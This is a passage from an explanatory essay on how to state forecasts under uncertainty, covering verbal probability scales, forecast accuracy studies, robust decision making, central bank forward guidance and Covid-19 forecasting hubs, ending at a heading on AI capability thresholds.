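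The scales also differ from one another. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% for the IPCC. Of these three scales, only the IPCC's therefore includes a 95% chance under "likely".

According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers also tend to underestimate high chances and overestimate low ones when these are expressed in words. This could change the board's vote. Suppose the hydrologist writes "very likely" for 90% and "very unlikely" for 10%, and a reader takes them to mean 65% and 35%. The reader will think rationing reduces expected loss by 15 instead of 40, and would wrongly reject it if it cost 20.

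European avalanche services grade danger from 1 to 5, and scientists intend the levels to represent an exponential rise in danger. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked people who use Scottish forecasts how likely someone crossing a large steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each level. Their average answers rose in nearly equal steps: 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%. The respondents overestimated the chance of an avalanche but underestimated how much more dangerous each level is than the one below, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to go out on a level 3 day instead of a level 2 day. Professional forecasters made the same mistakes.

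### How much accuracy does rounding cost?

Even if everyone agreed on what words like "likely" meant, a few such words can't distinguish as many levels of probability as percentages can. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The data covered 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

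Friedman and colleagues sorted the forecasts into categories and moved each one to the middle of its category. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much the Brier penalty had grown on each question. These are the average increases:

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, with the official 2015 US ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
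| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, as when analysts write only "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Rounding increased the penalties of superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, by such large percentages partly because those penalties were already tiny. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises the penalty to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. A few questions like that pull up the average, but the median increase for superforecasters was still 142% when forecasts were rounded into two categories.

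For most forecasters, though, using the official seven-step scale reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The results are therefore a strong argument against using only two or three categories but a weak one against using seven, except for the best forecasters. The calculation assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its official range. Wintle and colleagues showed that they don't, so the loss of accuracy in practice is probably larger.

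The study also can't show how much precision helps with distant thresholds, because the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. Its most encouraging result is that practice and about an hour of training in probability predicted who could make fine distinctions, while education and numeracy hardly did.

### Numbers that are badly wrong

Precise forecasts can still be very inaccurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

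If the hydrologist's 90% and 10% were that unreliable, the true figures would be 57% and 32%, and rationing would reduce the expected loss by 12.5 instead of 40. Rationing would still be worth paying 10 for, but only just. A board that paid 15 would have wasted money by trusting a forecast that seemed to leave no room for doubt.

The officials who answered with terms such as "likely" and "almost certain" were about as overconfident as those who gave numbers. With numbers, however, someone can discover the error and correct it. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. But they were answering quick surveys, so the results describe their first impressions better than the reports they would write after weeks of work.

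There is some evidence from survey experiments with national security professionals that people become more overconfident when they have to state their own estimates as numbers, especially the weaker forecasters (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*). But people who received numerical estimates from others became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information. Producing the numbers therefore seems riskier than reading them, which is a reason to train forecasters and check their records.

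### Stories that sound likely

Readers who get scenarios without probabilities will usually supply their own, as Schneider complained about the IPCC's emissions scenarios, and a good story tends to raise those probabilities. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though added detail cannot make a story more likely.

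Peter Scoblic, who studies how governments plan for the future, and Tetlock give a more recent example in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They say people may think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. A planner who made this mistake might spend too much on the Taiwan Strait and too little on everything else.

Asking for a probability makes the error visible but doesn't prevent it, since Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave probabilities and still made it. If one department puts the Taiwan war at 6% and another puts war from any cause at 4%, a reader can see that at least one estimate is wrong, because the second includes the first. If both departments had called their scenarios "plausible", the conflict would be hidden.

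### What a number can hide

The most familiar complaint about probabilities is that they look more precise than they are. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond the analyst's greater conviction. The difference can be meaningful when the forecaster is good, since superforecasters could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability on short-range questions. But it would hardly matter to the water board, because both numbers are far above the 30% at which rationing becomes worthwhile.

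More seriously, an average can conceal disagreement. Suppose half the experts think rationing would cut the chance of a shortage from 50% to 10%, and the other half think the chance is 10% either way. The average reduction is 20 points, at which rationing exactly breaks even, even though half the experts think it is worth twice its cost and the rest think it is useless. The average is a fair guide if the board has to vote today, but it doesn't show how much the board could gain by waiting a month to find out who is right.

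Critics doubt that a probability means anything for an event without precedent. John Stuart Mill thought probability estimates had no real value unless they came from plenty of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of some questions about the distant future that "We simply do not know." The tournament results don't refute them, since nearly all the questions closed within months. Scoblic and Tetlock themselves say that even the best forecasters do little better than chance three to five years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) is more careful, saying that Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found accuracy falling as events became more distant, but had no data on whether forecasting beyond three or five years was futile.

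In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues published results on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that how far ahead forecasts are useful depends on the subject, so a general ban on long-range probabilities would exclude some good ones. The results don't support assigning a probability to something that has never happened and resembles nothing that has.

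Nathaniel Cooke, writing about global catastrophes, worries that headline probabilities draw attention away from what people can change. An earthquake is a disaster for a village partly because its houses are badly built and it has no warning system. Someone who reads only about a 5% chance of a deadly earthquake may see it as a matter of luck, when better houses would save most of the people. Cooke says some people make large life decisions from a table of such probabilities without examining how the catastrophes would happen.

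This objection seems right about single probabilities, and the board member who saw 18% would agree. It is much weaker against conditional probabilities. "A 5% chance with the present houses and 1% with reinforced ones" draws attention to the houses. But somebody has to think of reinforcing them first, and a forecaster who only answers the questions she receives may never think of it.

Avalanche services have similar reasons for avoiding numbers. Ebert and colleagues note that a danger level covers a whole region while the risk varies from slope to slope, and that skiers' own choices affect the chance of triggering an avalanche. They also point out that a 10% chance is "unlikely" in ordinary speech, but that calling it that could be irresponsible when the result may be death. That is a reason to give the 10%, or at least to say what a skier should do about it.

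### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree even on a rough pair of conditional probabilities. For such cases, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts look for an option that does tolerably well across many futures, rather than the best option for the most likely one, and then find the conditions under which the chosen option fails.

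Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the options, the main uncertainties and what counts as a good result. They then use a computer model to test every option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. A small version for the water board might have three options and four futures. The entries are total costs, including the damage from any shortage.

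| Future | Do nothing | Repair leaks | Build a pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet decade | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Moderate drought | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Severe drought | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Severe drought and fast population growth | 100 | 80 | 30 |

The next step is to calculate each option's regret, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in that future. In a severe drought, repairing leaks costs 40 and a pipeline costs 30, so repairs have a regret of 10. Across the first three futures, the largest regret is 10 for repairs, 30 for the pipeline and 40 for doing nothing. Repairs become the candidate plan because their largest regret is the smallest of the three.

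The analysts then look for futures in which the candidate does badly and work out what those futures have in common. The pattern is easy to see in this example, because repairs have a regret of 50 when a severe drought coincides with fast population growth. When there are thousands of futures, analysts use a computer to find the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. RAND analysts did this for a water agency in southern California and found that its plan did badly if rainfall fell sharply while climate change cut the supply of imported water and less rain soaked into the ground.

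Finally, the analysts try to improve the plan and test it again. The board might repair the leaks now, buy land for a pipeline, and build it only if the population passes a stated level. This would give the board a structural condition to watch without requiring a population forecast.

### Who chooses the futures?

One objection is that analysts still judge probabilities when they choose which futures to include, and here that choice determines what the board does. If they leave out fast population growth, the fourth row of the table, the board repairs leaks. If they include it and the board wants the smallest possible maximum regret, the board builds the pipeline, because the largest regrets are then 70 for doing nothing, 50 for repairs and 30 for the pipeline.

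Wheatcroft and colleagues make this objection to choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Britain's National Grid had praised the approach for not depending on probabilities, as long as the cases covered "a range of credible outcomes". But an analyst who drops a scenario because it isn't credible has judged its probability to be low. Counting the futures in which an option succeeds doesn't avoid judgments about probability either. Repairs do well in three of the four rows, but calling that a 75% success rate would give every row the same probability, as Wigley and Raper did with the emissions scenarios.

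Defenders of robust decision making can accept much of this. They include extreme futures at the start because testing them is cheap, and only then ask how likely a bad one would have to be to change the decision, as Lempert and colleagues suggested for climate policy. Suppose the board considers the first three futures equally likely. Repairs then cost 20 on average across those three, and 80 in the fourth. If the chance of the fourth future is *q*, the expected cost of repairs is

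20 × (1 − *q*) + 80 × *q*

and the pipeline always costs 30. The two are equal when *q* is one sixth. The board should therefore repair the leaks unless it puts the chance of a severe drought with fast growth above about 17%.

Robust decision making still needs some probabilities, and the 17% depends on treating the other three futures as equally likely. The method also can't test a future that nobody has imagined.

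### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Scenario planners are supposed to be good at imagining such futures. The physicist Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND during the Cold War because nobody had experience of nuclear war from which to estimate its chances. He hoped scenarios would give policymakers "ersatz experience". Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* warns that planners who think about possibilities instead of probabilities avoid some errors but are still prone to many biases.

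Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with short-range forecasts. Their example is a RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. A government can't prepare fully for all four, and nobody can forecast reliably that far ahead. So they suggest giving each scenario a cluster of precise questions that will have answers within a few years. For a triumphant China, these include whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023 and whether it would control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. If the probabilities for the whole cluster rise together, the government can start to adjust before any of the events happens.

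A forecasting question must be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. This stops analysts from deciding afterwards that events fitted their favourite scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock also want varied questions, including some whose answers could count against a scenario, because people who have imagined a future tend to see signs of it everywhere.

The plan depends on how strongly each question is connected to its scenario. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, so the answer to the question about growth above 10% was no. Suppose a government had given each of the four scenarios a 25% chance, and thought that growth above 10% had a 10% chance if China was on course to triumph and a 1% chance otherwise. The "no" would lower the chance of a triumphant China only from 25% to about 23%, while a "yes" would have raised it to about 77%. Questions like this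 are very informative when the rare answer occurs, but tell the government almost nothing the rest of the time. Scenario planners also usually decline to give the probabilities this calculation needs, both for the scenarios and for each answer under them.

Scoblic and Tetlock report no trial of the whole method. They say Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information, which is evidence that people can forecast the short-range questions well. That result doesn't show that people can use the answers to tell which long-range scenario is coming, and the test for China won't be over until 2050.

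The closest thing to a trial, *Conditional Trees* (2024), tested a way to choose the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts which events before 2030 would most change their minds about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Skilled forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own probability of a catastrophe. By this measure, the questions from the interviews were several times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. But the forecasters were predicting changes in their own opinions, and those changes could all make their opinions less accurate.

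## What happened when central banks and epidemic modellers used conditions and ranges?

Central banks have already used dates, conditions and ranges in public forecasts of things they partly control. A central bank that forecasts its own interest rate is predicting its own decision. People also borrow, invest and hire according to what it publishes, which affects the unemployment and inflation that the bank will respond to later.

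The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had cut its main rate almost to zero by December 2008 and had little room to cut further. It could still make longer loans cheaper by persuading people that the rate would stay low, because the cost of a five-year loan depends on the short-term rates lenders expect over those five years. Economists call a central bank's statements about its future rates forward guidance.

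### From a date to a condition

At first the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the FOMC, said only that rates would stay exceptionally low "for some time", and later "for an extended period". In August 2011 it named a date. Its *FOMC statement* (2011) said that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates "at least through mid-2013". Three of the ten voting members preferred the old wording. The committee later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. These changes didn't make the 2011 statement false, because "at least" gave an earliest date and no latest one.

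When a central bank changes a date, people can't tell why. Moving it from 2013 to 2014 might mean that the committee expected a longer slump, or that it would tolerate more inflation. A condition lets people revise the date themselves. If unemployment is higher than they expected, they can assume, without waiting for a new statement, that low rates will last longer.

In December 2012 the committee replaced the date with conditions. The Federal Reserve (2012) expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and people's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said the old date and the new threshold both implied a first increase in 2015.

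Unemployment then fell faster than the committee had expected. By March 2014 it was close to the 6.5% threshold, and the committee dropped the figure, as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve again reduces bond purchases, keeps key rate near zero* (2014) reported. The Federal Reserve (2014) said its intentions had not changed, and Bernanke's successor, Janet Yellen, repeated this in the Federal Reserve's *Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014).

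Unemployment fell below 6.5% the following month, but the committee didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. "At least through mid-2015" was therefore a much better guide to when rates would rise than the threshold. Neither statement was false, since each gave only a minimum, but anyone who treated 6.5% as the signal for an increase would have expected it about 20 months too soon.

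### A forecast or a promise?

While the Fed's guidance still gave the date as "late 2014", *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguished two ways to read such guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, forecasts the economy and what the central bank will probably do about it. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a course of action, and is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast.

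The difference matters to a builder deciding whether to start a block of flats. She may cancel the project if she takes "late 2014" as a forecast that the economy will be weak until then, but may go ahead if she takes it as a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovers.

Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters reacted to Fed statements between 1994 and 2007. When a statement made investors expect higher rates, forecasters predicted less unemployment and more inflation. They should have predicted the opposite if rates were expected to rise only because the Fed had become stricter, which suggests they thought the Fed knew something good about the economy. The results since the financial crisis were similar but too imprecise for firm estimates.

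A central bank that wants to make a promise therefore has to overcome people's habit of reading its statements as forecasts. It also has to persuade them that it will keep the promise. Once the economy has recovered, the promise of low rates has already had its benefit, and the bank will be tempted to raise rates to control inflation. People can foresee this, and only the bank's reputation binds it to its promise.

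A condition can make such a promise less risky. Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed and a co-author of the paper, had voted for the 2011 date and also proposed keeping rates at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. In the paper's model, the second condition helped to limit inflation if the economy recovered unexpectedly fast, as long as people believed the rule. The committee was more cautious in 2012, saying that it "currently anticipates" low rates, which is closer to a forecast than a promise.

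Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* that the Fed would have done better in the first years after the crisis by simply following a rule. From late 2011, after the committee began giving dates, the part of its guidance that worked as a promise appears to have raised economic activity and moved inflation closer to the target. So dates can work as promises even when their wording is tentative. These estimates depend on a model of what would have happened without the guidance, which nobody can observe.

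### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

The Bank of England adopted a threshold in August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor. Unemployment was 7.8%. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) said the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Any of three "knockouts" would end this guidance:

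- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher 18 to 24 months ahead.
- People's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer stable enough.
- The Bank's financial regulators judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way they couldn't otherwise contain.

The first knockout is triggered when a forecast probability reaches 50%, like the trigger that left the hydrologist with no correct number to publish. The committee avoided her problem in two ways. It calculated the probability on the assumption that the rate would stay at 0.5%, so raising the rate in response wouldn't have made the forecast wrong. It also said there was no presumption that a breach would lead to an immediate increase.

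The committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after its forecast period, which ended in the third quarter of 2016, as during it. By November 2013 it saw a two-in-five chance of unemployment reaching 7% by the end of 2014. City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported this as a radical shift from a prediction that unemployment would stay above 7% until summer 2016. The shift was large, but the newspaper had turned even odds of reaching 7% before or after that date into a prediction the committee never made.

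Unemployment crossed the threshold even sooner. It was 7.1% in the three months to November 2013, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), and fell below 7% in February. The Bank of England (2014) then announced that the August guidance no longer applied.

The main reason was that the committee overestimated productivity growth. It had expected output per worker to be growing by more than 1% a year by the end of 2013, but productivity hardly grew, so employers needed more people to produce the same output. Britain had about 30 million workers, so an error of one percentage point in productivity meant about 300,000 more people in work. That was enough to bring unemployment down from 7.8% to the 7% threshold, which required only about 260,000 if the labour force stayed the same size.

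Some employers may also have hired people because the guidance reassured them. The committee had tried to allow for this when it raised its growth forecast in August, partly because it expected the guidance to make low rates more effective. Grunberg and Modigliani recommended this kind of correction. The early crossing is therefore weak evidence of reflexivity.

Carney insisted that 7% was only a "way station" at which the committee would reconsider its policy, according to City AM's *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*. Economists seem to have understood this. The Bank of England's *Minutes January 2014* (2014) record that economists in a Reuters survey now expected unemployment to reach 7% sooner, in February 2015, but had not changed when they expected the first rate increase. Market prices, however, implied a first increase by spring 2015, a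 few months earlier than in December. Traders may have treated 7% as a trigger, or the economy may only have looked stronger to them.

In February the committee replaced the threshold with a description of what it would do next. It still saw spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of national output and expected any rate rises to be gradual. It next changed rates in August 2016, when it cut them, and first raised them in November 2017. Pat McFadden, a member of parliament, had told Carney in 2014 that the Bank was behaving like an "unreliable boyfriend", and by the time rates rose many people saw its guidance as a series of broken promises.

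The August 2013 guidance promised that interest rates wouldn't rise before unemployment fell to 7%, but not that they would rise then. Such a threshold stops being informative once the economy reaches it, and the committee had planned to reassess at that point without saying what it expected to decide. It could have published a rough probability that rates would rise within a year of unemployment reaching 7%. That number might have influenced borrowers, but without it they had to make their own estimates.

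### Did dates or conditions work better in markets?

*How to signal the future path of interest rates* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared types of guidance in several advanced economies when official rates were 1% or lower. It measured how much the interest rate on two-year government bonds moved after economic news, and how much professional forecasters disagreed about short-term rates a year ahead.

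| Type of guidance | Response of bond rates to news | Disagreement among forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as "an extended period" | About the same as without guidance | About the same |
| Tied to economic conditions | Smaller | About half |
| A date far ahead | Almost none | Almost none |
| A date close at hand | Much larger | Slightly larger |

The last row is surprising, since a date should reduce uncertainty. Ehrmann and colleagues explain it with a model in which each investor knows a little about the economy and learns the rest from market prices. When the central bank announces a date, investors rely more on the announcement and less on their own knowledge, so prices contain less information. A distant date tells them enough to make up for this loss, but a near one may not. The full paper, *Can more public information raise uncertainty* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues,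 2019), develops the model in more detail and also finds that every type of guidance reduces uncertainty when the central bank is also buying bonds.

Campbell (2019), in *Comment on “Can more public information raise uncertainty?”*, praised the international evidence but urged caution about the result for near dates. Central banks also choose their guidance to suit the circumstances, and they are most likely to announce a distant date in a deep slump, when no single piece of news would bring a rate increase much closer. The slump may therefore explain some of the calm in the third row.

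Reacting less to news may also not always be better. Investors who ignore the monthly figures avoid pointless trading if the bank keeps its date, but they miss evidence that could have warned them if it doesn't. The response under conditional guidance seems better, because investors should still react to news about the stated condition while paying less attention to everything else. The study measures how much markets moved, so it doesn't show which type of guidance led to the most accurate expectations.

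### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

The Bank of England forecasts inflation and growth and also guides expectations about its interest rate. For many years it published these forecasts as fan charts, in which a line for past data widens into coloured bands for the future. According to the August 2013 report, if circumstances identical to that day's occurred 100 times, the committee expected the outcome in any given quarter to fall in the darkest band 30 times and somewhere in the fan 90 times. The other 10 times, it could fall anywhere outside the fan.

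These ranges have stated chances, but they also come with conditions. The 2013 charts left out the most extreme outcomes of a disorderly crisis in the euro area. If such a crisis had a 5% chance and would certainly have pushed growth outside the fan, the overall chance of staying inside was 0.95 × 90%, or about 86%.

A more important condition is the path of interest rates. The Bank usually assumed that its rate would follow the path investors expected, even when the committee disagreed with them. Suppose investors expect the rate to rise to 3%, and the Bank forecasts that inflation would then be 1.5%, below its 2% target. Investors can infer that the committee thinks 3% is too high. They then lower their expectations, so the Bank has used its forecast to make the path it assumed less likely.

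The committee tried this in November 2022, when investors expected the rate to peak at about 5.25%. It forecast that such a path would bring a recession lasting until mid-2024 and reduce inflation to 1.4% in two years and zero in three. The governor, Andrew Bailey, said that rates would probably rise less than investors expected. But the rate reached 5.25% in August 2023. The recession was brief and shallow, and inflation was still above 3% in late 2025.

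In this rare case, a condition that the forecasters had publicly doubted came close to happening, and the forecast attached to it failed. But the forecast, like others that state one condition, also depended on many other assumptions besides the rate. Energy prices, for example, fell much faster than the Bank had assumed, which helped households keep spending.

Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above anything the Bank had forecast a year earlier. The Bank asked Bernanke to review its methods and published his findings in April 2024. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reports that he advised the Bank to eliminate its fan charts, which he thought had "weak conceptual foundations" and attracted little public attention. He also wanted the Bank to give less prominence to the central forecast based on market rates, and to say clearly when it disagreed with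 the market. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reports that he favoured publishing scenarios instead, because he thought they would show why the committee had chosen its policy and how well that policy would work if the committee was wrong about the economy.

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large errors that prompted the review. Other forecasters also missed the surge. Bernanke objected to the fan charts because the probabilities had a poor basis and few people used them, and neither objection depends on reflexivity.

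Dropping the fan charts means no longer publishing the probability that inflation will be above, say, 3% in two years. A pension fund may need that number even if most of the public ignores it. Tomasz Wieladek, responding in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection by Aikman and Barwell, warned that guiding rate expectations with scenarios might raise UK risk premia, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk, if investors can't tell which scenario the committee thinks most likely. Wieladek works for an investment firm, and such firms were among the users of the probabilities.

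The Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. In May 2025 it published two scenarios beside its central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. That November it began publishing a paragraph by each committee member explaining their vote, which gives readers some idea of which members are worried about which scenario. Bernanke had not asked the committee to publish its own expected path for interest rates, and economists were still debating in 2026 whether it should.

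An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credits New Zealand's central bank with pioneering forecasts that include a conditional path for its own interest rate. Australia's and the euro area's central banks now publish scenarios for shocks such as higher energy prices. The article notes that all these banks still organise their public statements around a central forecast. Central banks have usually added scenarios to their older forms of forecast rather than replacing them.

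### Half a million deaths if nobody did anything

Epidemic modellers face a stronger version of the same difficulty. A central bank influences the economy through its own decisions, but the course of an epidemic depends on whether millions of people go to work, visit their parents or stay at home, and many of them read the forecasts and may change their behaviour in response.

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9 on Covid-19. They estimated that the epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour spontaneously, a condition they called unlikely. Isolating the sick and protecting the elderly might halve the deaths, but the epidemic would still overwhelm hospitals. They therefore favoured much stricter measures to suppress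 the virus.

It also simulated a policy with triggers. In one version, the government closes schools and imposes social distancing when intensive care units admit 100 Covid patients in a week, and relaxes these rules when weekly admissions fall to 50. The rules are in force about two thirds of the time. The trigger depends on hospital admissions rather than a forecast, so publishing the simulation wouldn't directly set it off.

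Britain locked down a week after the report. On 25 March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably not exceed 20,000 with the new measures in place. Some commentators claimed that he had cut his forecast from 500,000 to 20,000 in nine days. He replied that the 500,000 figure was for an epidemic without controls and that he stood by it. His critics had read two forecasts for different conditions as successive predictions of the same thing.

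In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues call pandemic models counter-performative, because their scenarios of rapid spread justified the quarantines that stopped those scenarios from coming true. They argue that such models shouldn't be seen as mainly for prediction. This is a fair defence of the 510,000 figure, but it could excuse any alarming number, because a modeller could always claim that the warning prevented the disaster.

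Ferguson's lower figure could be tested because its condition, a lockdown, was met. The figure was too optimistic. Recorded hospital deaths in the UK passed 20,000 on 25 April, while the lockdown was still fully in force. Far more people had caught the virus before the lockdown than the modellers had realised. This error matters more in judging Report 9 than the fact that half a million people did not die, since the report forecast that many deaths only if nothing was done to slow the epidemic.

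The unmitigated figure was also a poor baseline for judging the lockdown, because people would have changed their behaviour even without one. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared customer visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. People seemed to be staying at home mainly because they feared infection, and they stayed at home more where more deaths had been reported nearby. If Britain had imposed no rules, deaths might have been far below 510,000 but still far above the number that could be achieved with a lockdown. An official weighing the harm a lockdown would do needed that middle figure, which Report 9 didn't give.

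### Forecasting only a few weeks ahead

Forecasting only a short time ahead also limits the effect of reactions. Boeken and colleagues cite Johannes Bracher and his co-workers, who chose short horizons for Covid forecasts in 2021 because public health measures that nobody yet knew about would hardly affect the numbers so soon.

This works because deaths lag behind infections. Suppose that infections double every week and that deaths occur three weeks after infection. Suppose also that a frightening forecast leads to restrictions that stop infections from rising a week from now. Deaths four weeks from now will come from infections one week from now, so the restrictions can't change them. Deaths eight weeks from now will come from infections five weeks from now, which would be 32 times today's level without restrictions but only twice today's level with them. The forecast for week eight could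 therefore be wrong by a factor of 16.

Positive tests follow infections by only about a week, so reactions affect case counts sooner than deaths. In the same example, cases four weeks from now reflect infections three weeks from now, which would be eight times today's level without restrictions and twice today's level with them. Four weeks is therefore too long a horizon for forecasting cases, though it is short enough for forecasting deaths.

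The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began in April 2020, used horizons of this length. Every week, dozens of research groups submitted probabilities for the number of deaths and cases one to four weeks ahead, and the organisers combined them into a single forecast. In a 2022 evaluation of the death forecasts, Estee Cramer and colleagues found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, and that about two thirds of the 27 individual models they examined beat a simple baseline. Some teams also forecast much further ahead, and their errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as at one week.

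Forecasts of cases did worse. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined about 9.7 million of them, made by 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021. Most did better than a simple baseline overall. But ranges that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, which was when hospitals most needed a warning.

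People's reactions to the forecasts don't seem to be the main cause of these failures. Reactions to an alarming forecast would tend to make cases lower than predicted, but the worst errors came when cases rose faster than predicted. Short horizons reduced this feedback, but modellers could still miss that a new variant had begun to spread. Short horizons also made the forecasts less useful for planning, since a two-week forecast can help a hospital arrange staff but can't help a government decide how many vaccines to order for the autumn.

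Central banks can't rely on short-range forecasts to avoid feedback. Changes in interest rates take a year or more to have most of their effect on inflation, which is why the Bank of England's knockout used projected inflation 18 to 24 months ahead. A forecast of next month's inflation would be nearly free of feedback, but it would be almost no help to the committee in deciding what to do.

### Scenarios that lasted 22 weeks

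For longer-term planning, American modellers set up a second project in December 2020, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. It asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths for months ahead under the same stated assumptions. A typical round had four scenarios, made by combining two possibilities for each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccination and strong or weak restrictions. Each team gave probabilities for the outcomes within a scenario, but the hub gave none for the scenarios themselves, which is similar to the IPCC's approach.

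The organisers also had to decide how to combine the teams' projections. Suppose one team projects 100 to 200 deaths a day and another projects 400 to 500. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 250 to 350, which is outside both teams' ranges. The hub's preferred method instead averages the probabilities that the teams give each outcome, so the combined projection includes both possibilities and shows that the teams disagree.

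Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated the hub in 2023, using nearly 1.8 million national and state projections. They first identified which scenarios had stayed close to reality and for how long. On average, the assumptions held for 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them. During that time, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the results about as often as they should. Performance became much worse after a variant invalidated the assumptions.

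That is good evidence that conditional projections can be well calibrated months ahead, whereas the Forecast Hub's case forecasts were often poorly calibrated within weeks. But the comparison makes the scenarios look better than they were, because Howerton and colleagues could pick out the valid periods afterwards. An official reading a projection on its release day didn't know which of the four scenarios would be closest to reality or when all four would fail.

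In spring 2021, six teams projected COVID-19 cases using data up to late March and four scenarios that varied the pace of vaccination and the strength of restrictions. They projected a rise into May and a sharp fall by July. None of the scenarios included a variant as contagious as Delta, which was spreading widely by July, and cases climbed steeply through August.

Adding a new variant to the scenarios helped less than the modellers might have hoped. That autumn the hub combined two assumptions about vaccinating children with two about whether a more transmissible variant would appear. Omicron appeared, but it also infected many people who were immune to earlier variants, which the scenarios had not assumed. A reader who checked the conditions could have seen "new variant" and thought the projection still applied.

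Failed scenarios may still have helped officials decide whether to vaccinate children. If vaccination lowered hospital admissions by a similar proportion under each assumption about variants, officials could have relied on that reduction even when the projected totals were wrong. Howerton and colleagues' scores don't test this, because no state could both vaccinate its children and leave them unvaccinated in the same autumn.

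The hub replaced its scenarios every month or two, much as the Fed rewrote its statements, but old projections stayed in circulation. Anyone who had used the spring projections to plan for autumn needed to be told in June that Delta had made those projections obsolete. The hub could have helped by listing early signs that each scenario no longer applied, such as the share of infections caused by a variant the scenario had left out.

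## How should forecasts of AI capability thresholds be stated?

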